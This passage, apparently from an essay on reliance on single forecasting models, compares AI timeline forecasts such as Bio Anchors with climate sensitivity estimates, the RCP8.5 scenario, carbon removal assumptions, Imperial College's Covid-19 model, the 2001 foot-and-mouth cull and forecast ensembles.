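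Kaplan replied within days that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, including reinforcement learning, and is easy to game. Companies usually want a good score on a benchmark, but a company close to a limit would want a bad one. It might get one by making its model worse at predicting the test text without making the model less useful.

He also expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. If so, the unit would change how companies build AI as well as how they measure it. Kaplan still published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. Other researchers can therefore test the measure on two companies' data before any limit depends on it.

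## Climate science: a warming range, a high-emissions scenario and a technology

Climate scientists have had a shared estimate for far longer than AI researchers have. In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the Earth by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The main international assessment still gave that range in 2013. The field later adopted a default high-emissions scenario, which its developers had never meant as a forecast, and a standard remedy that relied on a technology hardly anyone had built.

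### How two modelling groups produced a range

Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, started from simple physics. Doubling the carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts of heating to each square metre of the Earth. The climate sensitivity is then

sensitivity = added heating ÷ λ,

where λ is the extra heat, in watts per square metre, that the Earth loses to space for each degree it warms. If only the temperature changed, λ would be about 4 and the warming 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat. This halves λ and doubles the warming to 2°C. Melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight, which lowers λ to about 1.7. With an uncertainty of 0.8 either way, the panel got a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C and a likely value of 2.4°C.

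Clouds were the hardest part, because they both cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat. The panel therefore relied mainly on three-dimensional simulations of the atmosphere from two American government laboratories. Syukuro Manabe led one group and James Hansen the other.

| Simulation | Warming from doubled carbon dioxide | Where the panel found it |
|---|---|---|
| Manabe, first | about 3°C (one hemisphere) | Published paper |
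| Manabe, second | about 3°C (one hemisphere) | Unpublished manuscript |
| Manabe, third | about 2°C | Personal communication |
| Hansen, first | 3.5°C | Research proposal |
| Hansen, second | 3.9°C | Personal communication |

The third Manabe simulation had quadrupled the carbon dioxide, so the panel halved its result. The panel thought that Hansen's models exaggerated the extra warming from clouds, water vapour and melting ice, and that Manabe's mostly understated it. It took 2°C from Manabe as a lower bound and 3.5°C from the more realistic of Hansen's simulations as an upper bound. It then widened the range at both ends. It allowed only 0.5°C at the bottom because it had found no evidence of a strong cooling effect, and 1°C at the top because the effect of high clouds was so uncertain. That gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with a most probable value near 3°C. The panel called its bounds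 "at best informed guesses".

This range therefore depended on judgement as much as the weights in Bio Anchors did, but Charney had two detailed models to compare. Hansen (2024) recalls in a draft memoir that Charney was happy that they disagreed, because he could use the difference to see how particular assumptions affected the warming. Neither model included heat transport by ocean currents, and both represented clouds crudely. The margins allowed for errors that comparing the two models could not reveal.

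### The same figures with a new meaning

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, adopted the range in its early reports. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's chair and a former member of Charney's panel, presented the range to governments as one of his key messages at the first conference of the UN climate treaty in 1995.

In 1998 Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued that scientists had kept the same figures while changing their meaning and the basis for them. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, traces the change in meaning. Climate modellers first used sensitivity, the amount a model warms when its carbon dioxide is doubled, to compare their models. When they had to brief governments, they used it as a shorthand for how much warming to expect. People then began to treat it as a property of the real climate that scientists could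 try to measure more precisely.

Charney's panel gave no probability for its range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, as *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) points out. In 2013 the IPCC gave the same range a probability of more than 66%, which left up to a one-in-three chance that the true value lay outside it. A negotiator who saw the same range in both documents could easily have missed the difference.

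Van der Sluijs and colleagues thought the stability was useful. Climate sensitivity served as what sociologists call a "boundary object", something that different groups can use together without agreeing exactly on what it means. Modellers treated it as an open research question, while negotiators treated it as fixed. Governments could start planning, and scientists could keep arguing about clouds without seeming to withdraw their advice every few years.

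Other numbers have played the same role, with mixed results. The IPCC's first report offered, for discussion, rates for converting methane and other gases to carbon dioxide over three periods. Governments soon treated these rates as exact, and carbon markets used them to set prices. In 2007 the IPCC published a box showing how much rich countries would have to cut emissions to keep warming below 2°C. Negotiators accepted it as a common reference until the scientists behind it also calculated cuts for developing countries. Critics then objected that the calculation contained contestable judgements about fairness, and the box lost its authority. Shared numbers seem to work best when nobody has to examine the value judgements in them.

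The unit of measurement also proved hard to change. Because of sensitivity, people were used to summarising climate change as a rise in global temperature, and the European Union adopted a 2°C limit in 1996. Developing countries and activists who thought 2°C unsafe asked for a limit of 1°C or 1.5°C, still expressed as a rise in global temperature. Similarly, critics of Bio Anchors have argued for other dates while still counting computing operations.

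The stable range also had drawbacks. *Beyond consensus* (van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen, 2010) argues that panels seeking agreement tend to anchor on positions they have already agreed, and give too little space to disputes that matter for policy. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) focuses more on policymakers, who might fix on the expected outcome and neglect extreme ones. The IPCC allows formal minority reports on its summaries, but *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) finds that IPCC members rarely use them.

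### Was the range simply right?

A simpler explanation for why the range lasted so long is that Charney's panel got it about right. A 2019 article in The Conversation compared the panel's estimate with measurements from the following 40 years. Carbon dioxide had risen by about 21% and the temperature by about 0.66°C, roughly as expected if doubling carbon dioxide causes 2.5°C of warming. This check is rough because the oceans delay warming, as Charney's panel had stressed, so the eventual figure should be higher. Other greenhouse gases also added to the warming, and air pollution masked some of it. Still, a sensitivity near zero or 10°C would be very hard to reconcile with those measurements.

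The IPCC's own revisions are harder to interpret.

| Year | Source | Range | Probability stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney and colleagues | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| 2007 | IPCC | 2.0–4.5°C | More than 66% |
| 2013 | IPCC | 1.5–4.5°C | More than 66% |
| 2020 | Sherwood and colleagues | 2.6–3.9°C | 66% |
| 2021 | IPCC | 2.5–4.0°C | "Likely" |

Widening the range back to its old limits in 2013 was a sensible response to conflicting evidence. *Why low-end ‘climate sensitivity’ can now be ruled out* (Carbon Brief, 2020), by the scientists behind the 2020 study, explains that estimates based on observed warming were then coming out around 2°C. Models and studies of the physical processes pointed to the upper part of Charney's range. Anchoring could have produced the same result, and the published figures aren't enough to tell how much it contributed.

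Researchers eventually narrowed the range by adding kinds of evidence that Charney lacked. Sherwood and colleagues combined evidence from the physical processes that amplify or reduce warming, the temperature record since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. How much this narrows the range depends on how independent the three kinds of evidence are. If three independent estimates each give 3°C with a standard error of 1°C, their average has a standard error of 1 ÷ √3, or about 0.6°C. If all three share the same error, the standard error of the average stays at 1°C.

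Sherwood and colleagues therefore used climate models to interpret all three kinds of evidence, but did not take their answer directly from the models. Because a common error could still affect all three, they tested how far it could spread and what happened if they dropped one kind of evidence. The 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C in those tests. They also found that for the sensitivity to be below 1.5°C, scientists would have to have missed a strong cooling effect from clouds, air pollution would have to have masked almost no warming, and estimates of the warmth three million years ago would have to be too high. The best single argument against values above 4.5°C is that the last ice age was not as cold as such values would imply.

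The 2020 range refers to a slightly different measure, which extrapolates from the first 150 years of warming. On Charney's measure, the range is 2.6 to 4.1°C. On either measure, the 2020 range lies inside the 1979 range and is about half as wide or less. The 1979 panel's central estimate was right, but its lower bound was too low.

Some scientists still disagree about how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 3°C, with a "very likely" range of 2 to 5°C, according to *Climate Sensitivity*, a newsletter article on the dispute. In 2023 Hansen and colleagues estimated 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, based mainly on the warming at the end of ice ages. The record heat of 2023 and 2024 raised similar doubts about a related measure, the warming at the time carbon dioxide has doubled after rising 1% a year for about 70 years. *Emergent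 Constraints on Climate Sensitivity and Recent Record-Breaking Warm Years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) included the recent data and estimated this warming at about 1.8°C, the same as the IPCC. That result counts against a sudden upward revision but does not settle the dispute over eventual warming.

### How a worst case became business as usual

Charney's panel did not feel competent to forecast what people would do. It noted that atmospheric carbon dioxide would double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use grew by 4% a year, but not until well into the twenty-second century if use stayed constant. To project the climate in a particular year, modellers need an assumed path for emissions.

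In the early 2010s, climate scientists used four scenarios, numbered by the extra heating in 2100. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre, about twice the effect of doubling carbon dioxide. It assumes heavy coal use and no climate policy. Keywan Riahi, who led the 2011 study that set it out, told reporters in 2026 that it "was never a likely case" (Deseret News, 2026). Detlef van Vuuren, who helped design its successors, called it a "low-probability, high-risk scenario" (DW).

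Yet many researchers and officials treated the scenario as business as usual. There were reasons to use it even without thinking it likely. It was the only one of the four without climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for comparing action with inaction. Economists had produced many other paths without climate policy, but modelling groups had not run them through the large climate models. Each run takes a lot of computing time, so the groups can run only a few scenarios. A very high path is also useful scientifically because strong warming is easier to tell apart from natural variation. Once the runs existed, a researcher studying crops or floods could download them and compare the results with everyone else's.

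Delay made the problem worse. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, acknowledge that the previous round began with economic projections in 2015 and didn't finish its climate runs until 2020. By then several of the projected years had already passed, and studies of the consequences for people and ecosystems had not yet begun.

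Critics were questioning the scenario's plausibility by 2017, partly because it required burning so much coal. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended it in 2020, arguing that total emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to it. But the four paths had barely separated by then, so the match was weak evidence about 2100.

The argument became political in 2026, when van Vuuren and colleagues wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, "have become implausible". They cited the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. Climate scientists replied on the blog RealClimate (2026) that every round of modelling gets new scenarios and that this set had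 been due for years. Roger Pielke Jr., a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, said people had known for a decade that it was implausible.

Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, estimates that the world is heading for about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than SSP5-8.5 implied. He attributes about 0.7°C of that gap to progress on emissions and the rest to the scenario never having been likely. On that estimate, critics who say the scenario was always implausible are right about more than half of the gap. The routine replacement of scenarios does not answer their complaint, which is about how people used the old one. The highest scenarios of three successive generations all gave between 4.6 and 4.9°C of warming, so people had roughly two decades to get used to a figure in that range.

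### Seven scenarios and no baseline

All seven scenarios in the new set include climate policy. The set is for CMIP7, the seventh round of a project in which modelling groups run the same experiments. Hausfather ran the scenarios through a simple climate model to get provisional temperatures.

| Scenario | What happens | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Countries roll back existing policies | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
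| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | High until mid-century, then steep cuts | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-low | Medium until 2040, then steady cuts | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming probably stays below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Warming passes 1.5°C, then large removals of carbon dioxide | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as is plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

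The central warming estimates for the high and medium scenarios differ by only 0.4°C, while the range within the high scenario is 1.8°C wide. Retiring RCP8.5 therefore does not rule out the temperatures people associated with it. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* says that warming above 4°C remains possible, and Hausfather estimates a one-in-four chance that warming will pass 4°C by 2150 under the medium scenario.

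Van Vuuren and colleagues say that nobody should treat the medium scenario as the most likely. They give no scenario a probability, because the methods for doing so need subjective judgements that the field does not agree on. That position is honest, but readers planning a sea wall will supply their own probabilities. The medium scenario seems the obvious candidate for the next default because it continues today's policies. Cotra, by contrast, gave a weight to each of her six estimates. This showed readers what she thought likely, though many of them remembered only the median.

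### A technology that the models needed

The lower-emissions scenarios raise the separate problem of a model putting a solution on the agenda. Bioenergy with carbon capture means growing plants, which absorb carbon dioxide, then burning them for energy, capturing the carbon dioxide released and storing it underground. If it works as intended, the process removes carbon dioxide from the air.

Economists build climate pathways with integrated assessment models, which represent energy, land use and the economy together. They typically set a limit on warming and have the computer look for a cheap way to meet it. The results favour removing carbon dioxide from the air late in the century, partly because the models discount future costs. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions today costs $50, while removing a tonne in 2080 will cost $200. At a discount rate of 5% a year, $200 paid 55 years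 from now counts as 200 ÷ 1.05⁵⁵, or about $14, so emitting the tonne now and removing it later appears much cheaper than avoiding it.

The calculation is correct if the technology arrives on time and at that price. But in 2018, when Silke Beck and Martin Mahony examined the technology's rise, the largest project of this kind, at an ethanol plant in Illinois, was designed to store only about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while pathways that met the 2°C limit commonly relied on removing billions.

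Lahn recounts Beck and Mahony's argument that the pathways had helped to make bioenergy with carbon capture legitimate. By including the technology in most pathways for staying below 2°C, modellers made it something that governments could discuss and plan for, without having to recommend it. Other ways of limiting warming may have received less attention as a result.

Modellers can reply that they were reporting arithmetic. If the world has already emitted nearly all the carbon dioxide that a warming limit allows, it must either stop almost at once or remove some later. This is a good reason to include some kind of removal, but a weaker one for including this technology on this scale, since that result depends on the discount rate, the assumed price and the alternatives that the modellers put in. Agreement between several economic models adds limited support if they make similar choices about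 all three.

All the newest scenarios that limit warming still depend on large amounts of carbon removal. The totals by 2150 range from 655 billion tonnes in the very low scenario to 2,360 billion in the low-to-negative one, counting all methods, including new forests. In the low-to-negative scenario, people remove 25 billion tonnes more from the air than they emit in 2100. Doing all of that with bioenergy plants would take 25,000 projects the size of the one in Illinois. Van Vuuren and colleagues considered how quickly removal could expand when they judged which low scenarios were plausible, so the criticism may have had some effect.

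### Where AI safety differs

The comparison with AI safety is weakest where climate science relies on established physics. In 1979 scientists could already calculate the heating from doubled carbon dioxide to within about 25%, and had tested their methods against laboratory measurements. The top of Charney's warming range was three times the bottom, whereas Cotra's estimates of the compute requirement spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. AI researchers have no established theory of how much computation a transformative model needs, so a panel of them could not have done what Charney's panel did.

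Climate scientists can also measure what they are predicting. They have a long temperature record and traces of past ice ages, and they used both to narrow the warming range. AI forecasters can check inputs such as algorithmic progress, but they have no earlier cases of transformative AI to study. Still, measurement does not guarantee quick correction. Utrecht University notes that emissions in recent years have largely followed a middle path, yet modellers did not replace the highest-emissions scenario until 2026.

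Funding is the other large difference. Separate government agencies ran the two groups that Charney compared, and teams on several continents built the seven economic models that supplied the new scenarios. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, paid for the reports by Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson. Having many funders gave climate science independent estimates of its central number, but it did not prevent the problems with RCP8.5 or bioenergy. Those arose because the field chose to run the same few scenarios so that everyone could compare results. Kokotajlo cited climate models when he urged AI forecasters to start from one shared model. Climate scientists, however, have kept dozens of models and shared the scenarios, and one of those scenarios, RCP8.5, came to be used as a default although it was a worst case.

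## Epidemiology: the Imperial College model and the 2001 foot-and-mouth cull

In March 2020 several groups of epidemiologists were modelling Covid-19 for the British government, but most people heard of only one model, from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London. The team's report of 16 March projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to slow the virus. A week later Britain went into lockdown, and many people came to believe the model was the reason.

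### What Report 9 modelled

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020) adapted an existing simulation of pandemic influenza. The simulation creates an artificial population from census data and gives each person a home and, if they have one, a school or workplace. Infectious people pass the virus on in those places or to people they meet elsewhere. About a third of infections happen at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the wider community.

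R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune and everyone behaves normally. Imperial set it at 2.4, based on how fast the epidemic had grown in Wuhan. The team also assumed that 0.9% of infected people would die, a figure it took from Chinese cases and adjusted to the ages of the British population. In the simulation, 81% of people eventually caught the virus. For a population of about 65 million, the simple formula

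deaths = population × share infected × share of infected people who die

gives 65 million × 0.81 × 0.009, or about 470,000, not far from the full model's 510,000. The extra detail mattered more for comparing policies, since only a model that contains schools can show what happens when they close.

Ferguson and colleagues called the scenario without any action unlikely, because people would change their behaviour even without orders. They used it as a baseline for measuring what each policy would achieve. Readers could easily mistake it for a forecast, much as people had taken RCP8.5 for business as usual.

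The report compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic but leaves R, the number of people each case infects at a given time, above 1 until enough people are immune. Suppression pushes R below 1, so cases fall. The best mitigation plan combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and reducing the contacts of people over 70. In the model, this plan halved deaths to about 250,000 and cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds, but that peak was still eight times what hospitals could provide.

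Suppression required the whole population to reduce its contacts, and infections would rise again whenever people stopped. Imperial expected distancing to be in force at least two thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived, perhaps 18 months later or more. The team left out the economic and ethical consequences but still concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time", while warning that it might not work in the long term.

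### The fortnight before the lockdown

Newspapers quickly connected the report with the change in policy. BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) did so in its headline, and The Independent's *Coronavirus* described a "chilling" paper that had upended the responses of President Trump and the British prime minister, Boris Johnson. Ferguson later gave the UK Covid-19 Inquiry a much longer history in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), the main source for these dates. The government got its scientific advice through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which had a modelling subgroup, SPI-M-O.

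| Date in March 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3rd | SAGE considers separate models of mitigation from Imperial and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), with similar results |
| 5th | SAGE considers further modelling, including work from Edinburgh and Cambridge |
| 13th | Health service representatives tell SAGE that hospitals could not cope under any of the mitigation plans |
| 15th | Ministers probably see Imperial's slides comparing mitigation with suppression |
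| 16th | Johnson announces the first restrictions; Imperial publishes Report 9 at 5 pm |
| 20th | SPI-M-O estimates that cases are doubling every three to five days |
| 23rd | SAGE agrees that more measures are needed; the lockdown begins |

The government therefore had the essential results almost two weeks before the public did. On 10 March Ferguson asked Downing Street officials whether they knew what an epidemic with 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. He thought they were treating the projections as unlikely to come true. SAGE had adopted a death rate close to Imperial's as its "reasonable worst case", although Ferguson considered it likely. That label may have led officials to expect that the projected deaths would not happen, and so to delay acting.

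Around 13 March, Ferguson asked the health service representatives directly whether hospitals could cope, and for the first time at a SAGE meeting they said no. The first systematic hospital data began to arrive at about the same time, and soon indicated that the epidemic was further advanced than anyone had assumed. According to Ferguson, the government had in effect chosen suppression by 15 March.

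If that is right, the published report cannot have caused the change of strategy. Imperial's work still contributed, since the slides came from Ferguson's team. But without Imperial, the government would have had a very similar warning from LSHTM.

Ferguson has an obvious interest in sharing the responsibility, and some colleagues remember the work being shared less equally. Leon Danon of Exeter University told the Inquiry that Imperial and LSHTM had dominated SPI-M-O's early work. Thomas House of Manchester called Imperial "overwhelmingly dominant" throughout the pandemic. In *Second Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), Ferguson answered that Imperial was never SAGE's only source, that no other country consulted as many modelling groups, and that many consulted only one. But he also said that Imperial and LSHTM at first had the only well-developed models SPI-M-O could use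 to compare measures against Covid-19. So for the decisions of March 2020, Britain had roughly two main models, with some support from others.

People outside government could easily have missed the second study, from LSHTM. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases* (Davies, Kucharski and colleagues, 2020) appeared in a journal on 2 June, eleven weeks after Imperial's *Report 9*. Imperial's online repository has recorded 168,863 downloads of *Report 9*.

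### How fast cases were doubling

The lockdown of 23 March is easier to link to new evidence about how fast the epidemic was growing. A week earlier, Johnson had said that without drastic action cases could double every five or six days. *Modelling that shaped the early COVID-19 pandemic response in the UK* (Brooks-Pollock, Danon and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis that found a doubling time of three days in Britain and several other European countries that month. Over two weeks, cases grow about fivefold if they double every six days and about 25-fold if they double every three.

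On 23 March SAGE concluded that the epidemic was growing faster than expected and that Britain, especially London, needed further measures. Imperial presented no new work at that meeting, and Report 9 had not modelled the kind of lockdown Johnson announced. Its most severe package closed schools and universities and cut social contacts by 75%, but cut contacts at work by only 25%. The timing is only indirect evidence of why ministers acted, but the doubling times explain it much better than the report does.

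Ferguson now puts the doubling time in mid-March at about four days, near the fast end of the range Imperial explored. The model's growth rate came from Wuhan and was somewhat too slow for Britain. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress had a similar fault, because it came from image classifiers. The epidemiologists found their error within days, once they had hospital data, but nobody published a better measurement of Cotra's input for two years.

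### What the model did not test

Critics objected that Imperial had tested too few of its many assumptions. The team published results for R₀ between 2.0 and 2.6 but used a single value for most other inputs, including how much each measure would reduce people's contacts. It is hard to judge how much to trust a conclusion without knowing whether it would hold if an input changed by a plausible amount.

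Ferguson accepts that the testing was limited. The simulation needed a lot of computing, and with more time the team would have varied the effects of distancing and household quarantine. But he argues that the main conclusion did not depend on such details. Demand for critical care is proportional to the share of infected people who need it. If that share had been a third of what Imperial assumed, the best mitigation plan would still have required nearly three times as many beds as hospitals had. Imperial later got almost the same results for Britain from a much simpler model, as LSHTM had from its own.

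This is a strong defence of the claim that mitigation would fail, but a weaker one of claims about which measures would succeed, as the report's projections of deaths in Great Britain over two years show. In the two right-hand columns, the government imposes distancing whenever critical-care units record more than 60 new Covid-19 cases in a week.

| R₀ | No action | Isolation, household quarantine and distancing | The same, with schools and universities closed |
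|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 47,000 | 5,600 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 62,000 | 6,900 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000 | 8,700 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000 | 12,000 |

Raising R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths by a third if nobody acts, but more than doubles them under either package. Ferguson later estimated R₀ at about 2.8 to 3, above the range in the table. He says that at that level only the most intensive package could be expected to bring R below 1.

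Imperial's model also left out spontaneous changes in behaviour. Steven Riley, who worked in the same research centre as Ferguson, had included them in a paper that SPI-M-O discussed on 11 March. In his model, people who saw hospitals overwhelmed would avoid one another and prolong the epidemic to as long as 18 months, so mitigation could not end it quickly. Ferguson thought the historical record did not support such a long delay. He later pointed to Bulgaria, where a wave in late 2020 killed 0.25% of the population in two months. Although the two models used quite different assumptions, the results of both were evidence against mitigation.

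Others complained that Imperial took a month to release its computer code. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, later provided files for reproducing the main tables, and the code-checking project CODECHECK issued a certificate for them. The certificate is good evidence that the program produces the published numbers, but it doesn't show whether the assumptions were right.

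### What the Inquiry concluded

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry blamed the UK's four governments more than the modellers. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, it was clear by 13 March 2020 that there were several times as many cases as previously estimated and that slowing the virus would not be enough to protect hospitals. The Inquiry thought the lockdown should have started a week earlier, and that introducing restrictions sooner might have made it shorter or unnecessary. It rejected the view that imposing the lockdown was a mistake.

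The Inquiry judged SAGE's advice to be of high quality, but thought the government had limited its usefulness by not stating clear objectives. Ferguson makes the same complaint. British plans from before 2020 had assumed that hospitals would have to turn patients away in a severe pandemic. He thinks SAGE might have recommended suppression a little sooner if the government had said at the outset that this was unacceptable. The models could estimate how many beds each strategy would need, but ministers had to decide how large a shortage to tolerate.

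In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the Inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), records that SAGE met 105 times by February 2022 and drew on more than 350 scientists. Those totals cover two years, so they give little indication of how many people had a usable model in the first two months. Hallett recommends recruiting SAGE's experts openly in future.

The Inquiry's best-known figure is its estimate that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that this figure also came from one team, Ferguson's group, and that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as historical fact.

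The estimated 48% reduction is not excessive. If cases were doubling every four days, a week's delay would have multiplied them by about 3.4, although the restrictions of 16 March had probably slowed their growth by then. The estimate covers only the first wave. In *A consensus of evidence*, Medley, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, writes that the same restrictions a week earlier would have prevented deaths in that wave, but that a smaller first wave would have made later ones larger and more likely. SPI-M-O never agreed an estimate of its own.

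### How SPI-M-O compared models

SPI-M-O first met about Covid-19 on 27 January 2020 and grew to around 50 modellers. Civil servants turned a minister's question into one that modellers could answer, such as what would happen if schools reopened. At least two groups then worked on it separately. Members challenged one another's assumptions so routinely that "tell me why I'm wrong" became a catchphrase. The civil servants then wrote most of a consensus statement, which went to SAGE.

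At first the members settled their estimates of R by discussion. From about May 2020 they combined the results statistically, using at least three models and often more than ten, according to *Chapter 5*, the modelling chapter of an official report on the pandemic. They gave every model equal weight when estimating R. They also combined projections for the next few weeks, which Medley says were generally reliable.

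They did not average their longer scenarios, because an average can hide important disagreement. If three models put R at 0.8, 0.9 and 1.3, for example, the average of 1.0 suggests a stable epidemic, although two of the models show it shrinking and the third shows it growing fast. Publishing a range shows the disagreement, and asking why one model differs may uncover a mistake. For the scenarios, members looked for conclusions that held across several models, such as the likelihood of another wave as restrictions ended.

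Some useful advice needed very little modelling. Brooks-Pollock and colleagues describe a discussion about relaxing the rules for Christmas 2020. If R is R₁ while people mix freely and R₂ during a lockdown, returning to the original number of cases takes

days of lockdown = days of mixing × (R₁ − 1) ÷ (1 − R₂).

If the reproduction number is 2 during mixing (R₁) and 0.8 during lockdown (R₂), each day of mixing takes five days of lockdown to offset. A reader can check this on paper, which is a different kind of safeguard from a second simulation.

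The procedure worked least well early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the government needed it most. Imperial's centre had more than 150 staff and students and could reassign people immediately, while smaller groups took longer to contribute. Imperial published its first estimate of the death rate on 11 February, but SPI-M-O did not report one until after 1 March because it wanted comparable estimates from independent groups. Ferguson cites this as a case where caution delayed an important warning.

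### The foot-and-mouth cull

British modellers had been through a similar dispute in 2001, when foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs, spread across the country. Three modelling teams advised the government: one at Imperial that included Ferguson, one made up of researchers from Cambridge and Edinburgh, and one that worked with the government's Veterinary Laboratories Agency.

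The Imperial team predicted that killing animals on infected farms sooner would slow the epidemic, but that controlling it quickly would also require culling or vaccinating in a ring around each outbreak. The team expected culling to work better than vaccination. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, a critical article, quotes these conclusions and adds that Britain slaughtered about six million sheep and cattle. More than two million of these were killed for welfare reasons, largely because movement bans had left them stranded, so the total does not measure what the models recommended.

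The government aimed to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on neighbouring farms within 48, even if the neighbours' animals looked healthy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected farm infects 1.3 others, that 40% of those are neighbours, and that the cull reaches 80% of the neighbours before they can pass the virus on. Each infected farm then produces only 1.3 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.9, others that can spread the virus, and the epidemic shrinks. The cull also kills many healthy herds, because nobody can tell in advance which neighbours have caught the virus.

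Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and Abuse of Mathematical Models*, argued that the models were not fit to support a cull of neighbouring farms because the data on farms were poor and the models represented the spread of the virus too crudely. They also argued that the epidemic had peaked before the cull could have had much effect, so traditional controls, such as movement bans and slaughter on infected farms, were already working.

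The modellers replied that an epidemic can pass its peak and still last for months, and that the cull made this one decline faster. They also argued that a farm can spread the virus before a vet sees any symptoms, so waiting for confirmed cases would have been too late.

Both sides could be right about the course of the epidemic. If traditional controls had already reduced the 1.3 in the example to 0.95, cases would have fallen by 5% with each round of infection, and the cull would have increased that fall to about 35%. The epidemic would then have ended without the cull, but the cull would have made it much shorter. Whether a shorter epidemic was worth killing so many healthy animals is a value judgement. Later simulations that support the cull are unlikely to persuade anyone who rejects the models behind them.

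Three teams gave the government more protection against a programming error than one would have. But the teams relied on much of the same information about farms and outbreaks, so their agreement was not evidence against the complaint that this information was poor.

### Having one model and seeing one

In 2020 the British government had at least two detailed models of its main question, and its advisers compared them before the strategy changed, but the public mostly saw Imperial's. Critics could therefore treat a flaw in that model as a flaw in the whole case for suppression, although anyone who rejected it still had to explain LSHTM's results. Publishing the rival models sooner and more prominently would have largely corrected this. In a field with only one model, researchers would first have to build another.

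AI safety in 2020 was much closer to having only one model, since no other public forecast had inputs comparable to those in Bio Anchors. The outside experts who reviewed Open Philanthropy's reports could question an assumption, but that is less of a test than having a second team answer the same question from scratch. No body like SPI-M-O existed to commission a second forecast.

Since 2023 AI safety has become more like British epidemiology in March 2020, with several detailed models and one chart, METR's, that most people see. But the models overlap so much that AI safety has less independent work to draw attention to than Britain had then.

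## Methods for correcting reliance on one model, and how well they work

In Britain a government committee, SPI-M-O, compared the Covid-19 models. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the Covid-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. The hub let anyone submit forecasts in a common format, and every week it combined them into one. A young field can rarely recruit that many modellers, but it can test a model's inputs, pay for criticism, bring together people who disagree, or choose plans that depend less on its forecast.

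### Combining many forecasts

An ensemble is a set of models run on the same question. Combining their results lets some of the errors cancel. If 100 people die and two models forecast 80 and 130 deaths, the forecasts are off by 20 and 30, but their average, 105, is off by only 5.

By May 2022 more than 90 teams had contributed forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any data and code. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths in the United States, made up to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks. The score penalises wide ranges and ranges that miss the outcome. The paper compared each model's error with that of a baseline forecast that assumed deaths would stay at the latest week's level. The table gives the results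 for the combined forecast and some of the 27 others.

| Forecast | Error (baseline = 1) | Outcomes inside its 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| Second-best single model | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| A weak model (UCLA-SuEIR) | 1.37 | 31% |
| Least accurate model | 3.17 | 87% |

Combining forecasts mostly protects against picking a bad one. The combined forecast had the smallest error but barely beat the two best single models. Its advantage over a typical model was much larger, since the median error of the others was about 0.89, and nine of them did no better than the baseline. In April 2020 nobody could have known which model would turn out best. The combined forecast ranked first less often than any other model, but it was the only one that ranked in the top half more than 75% of the time.

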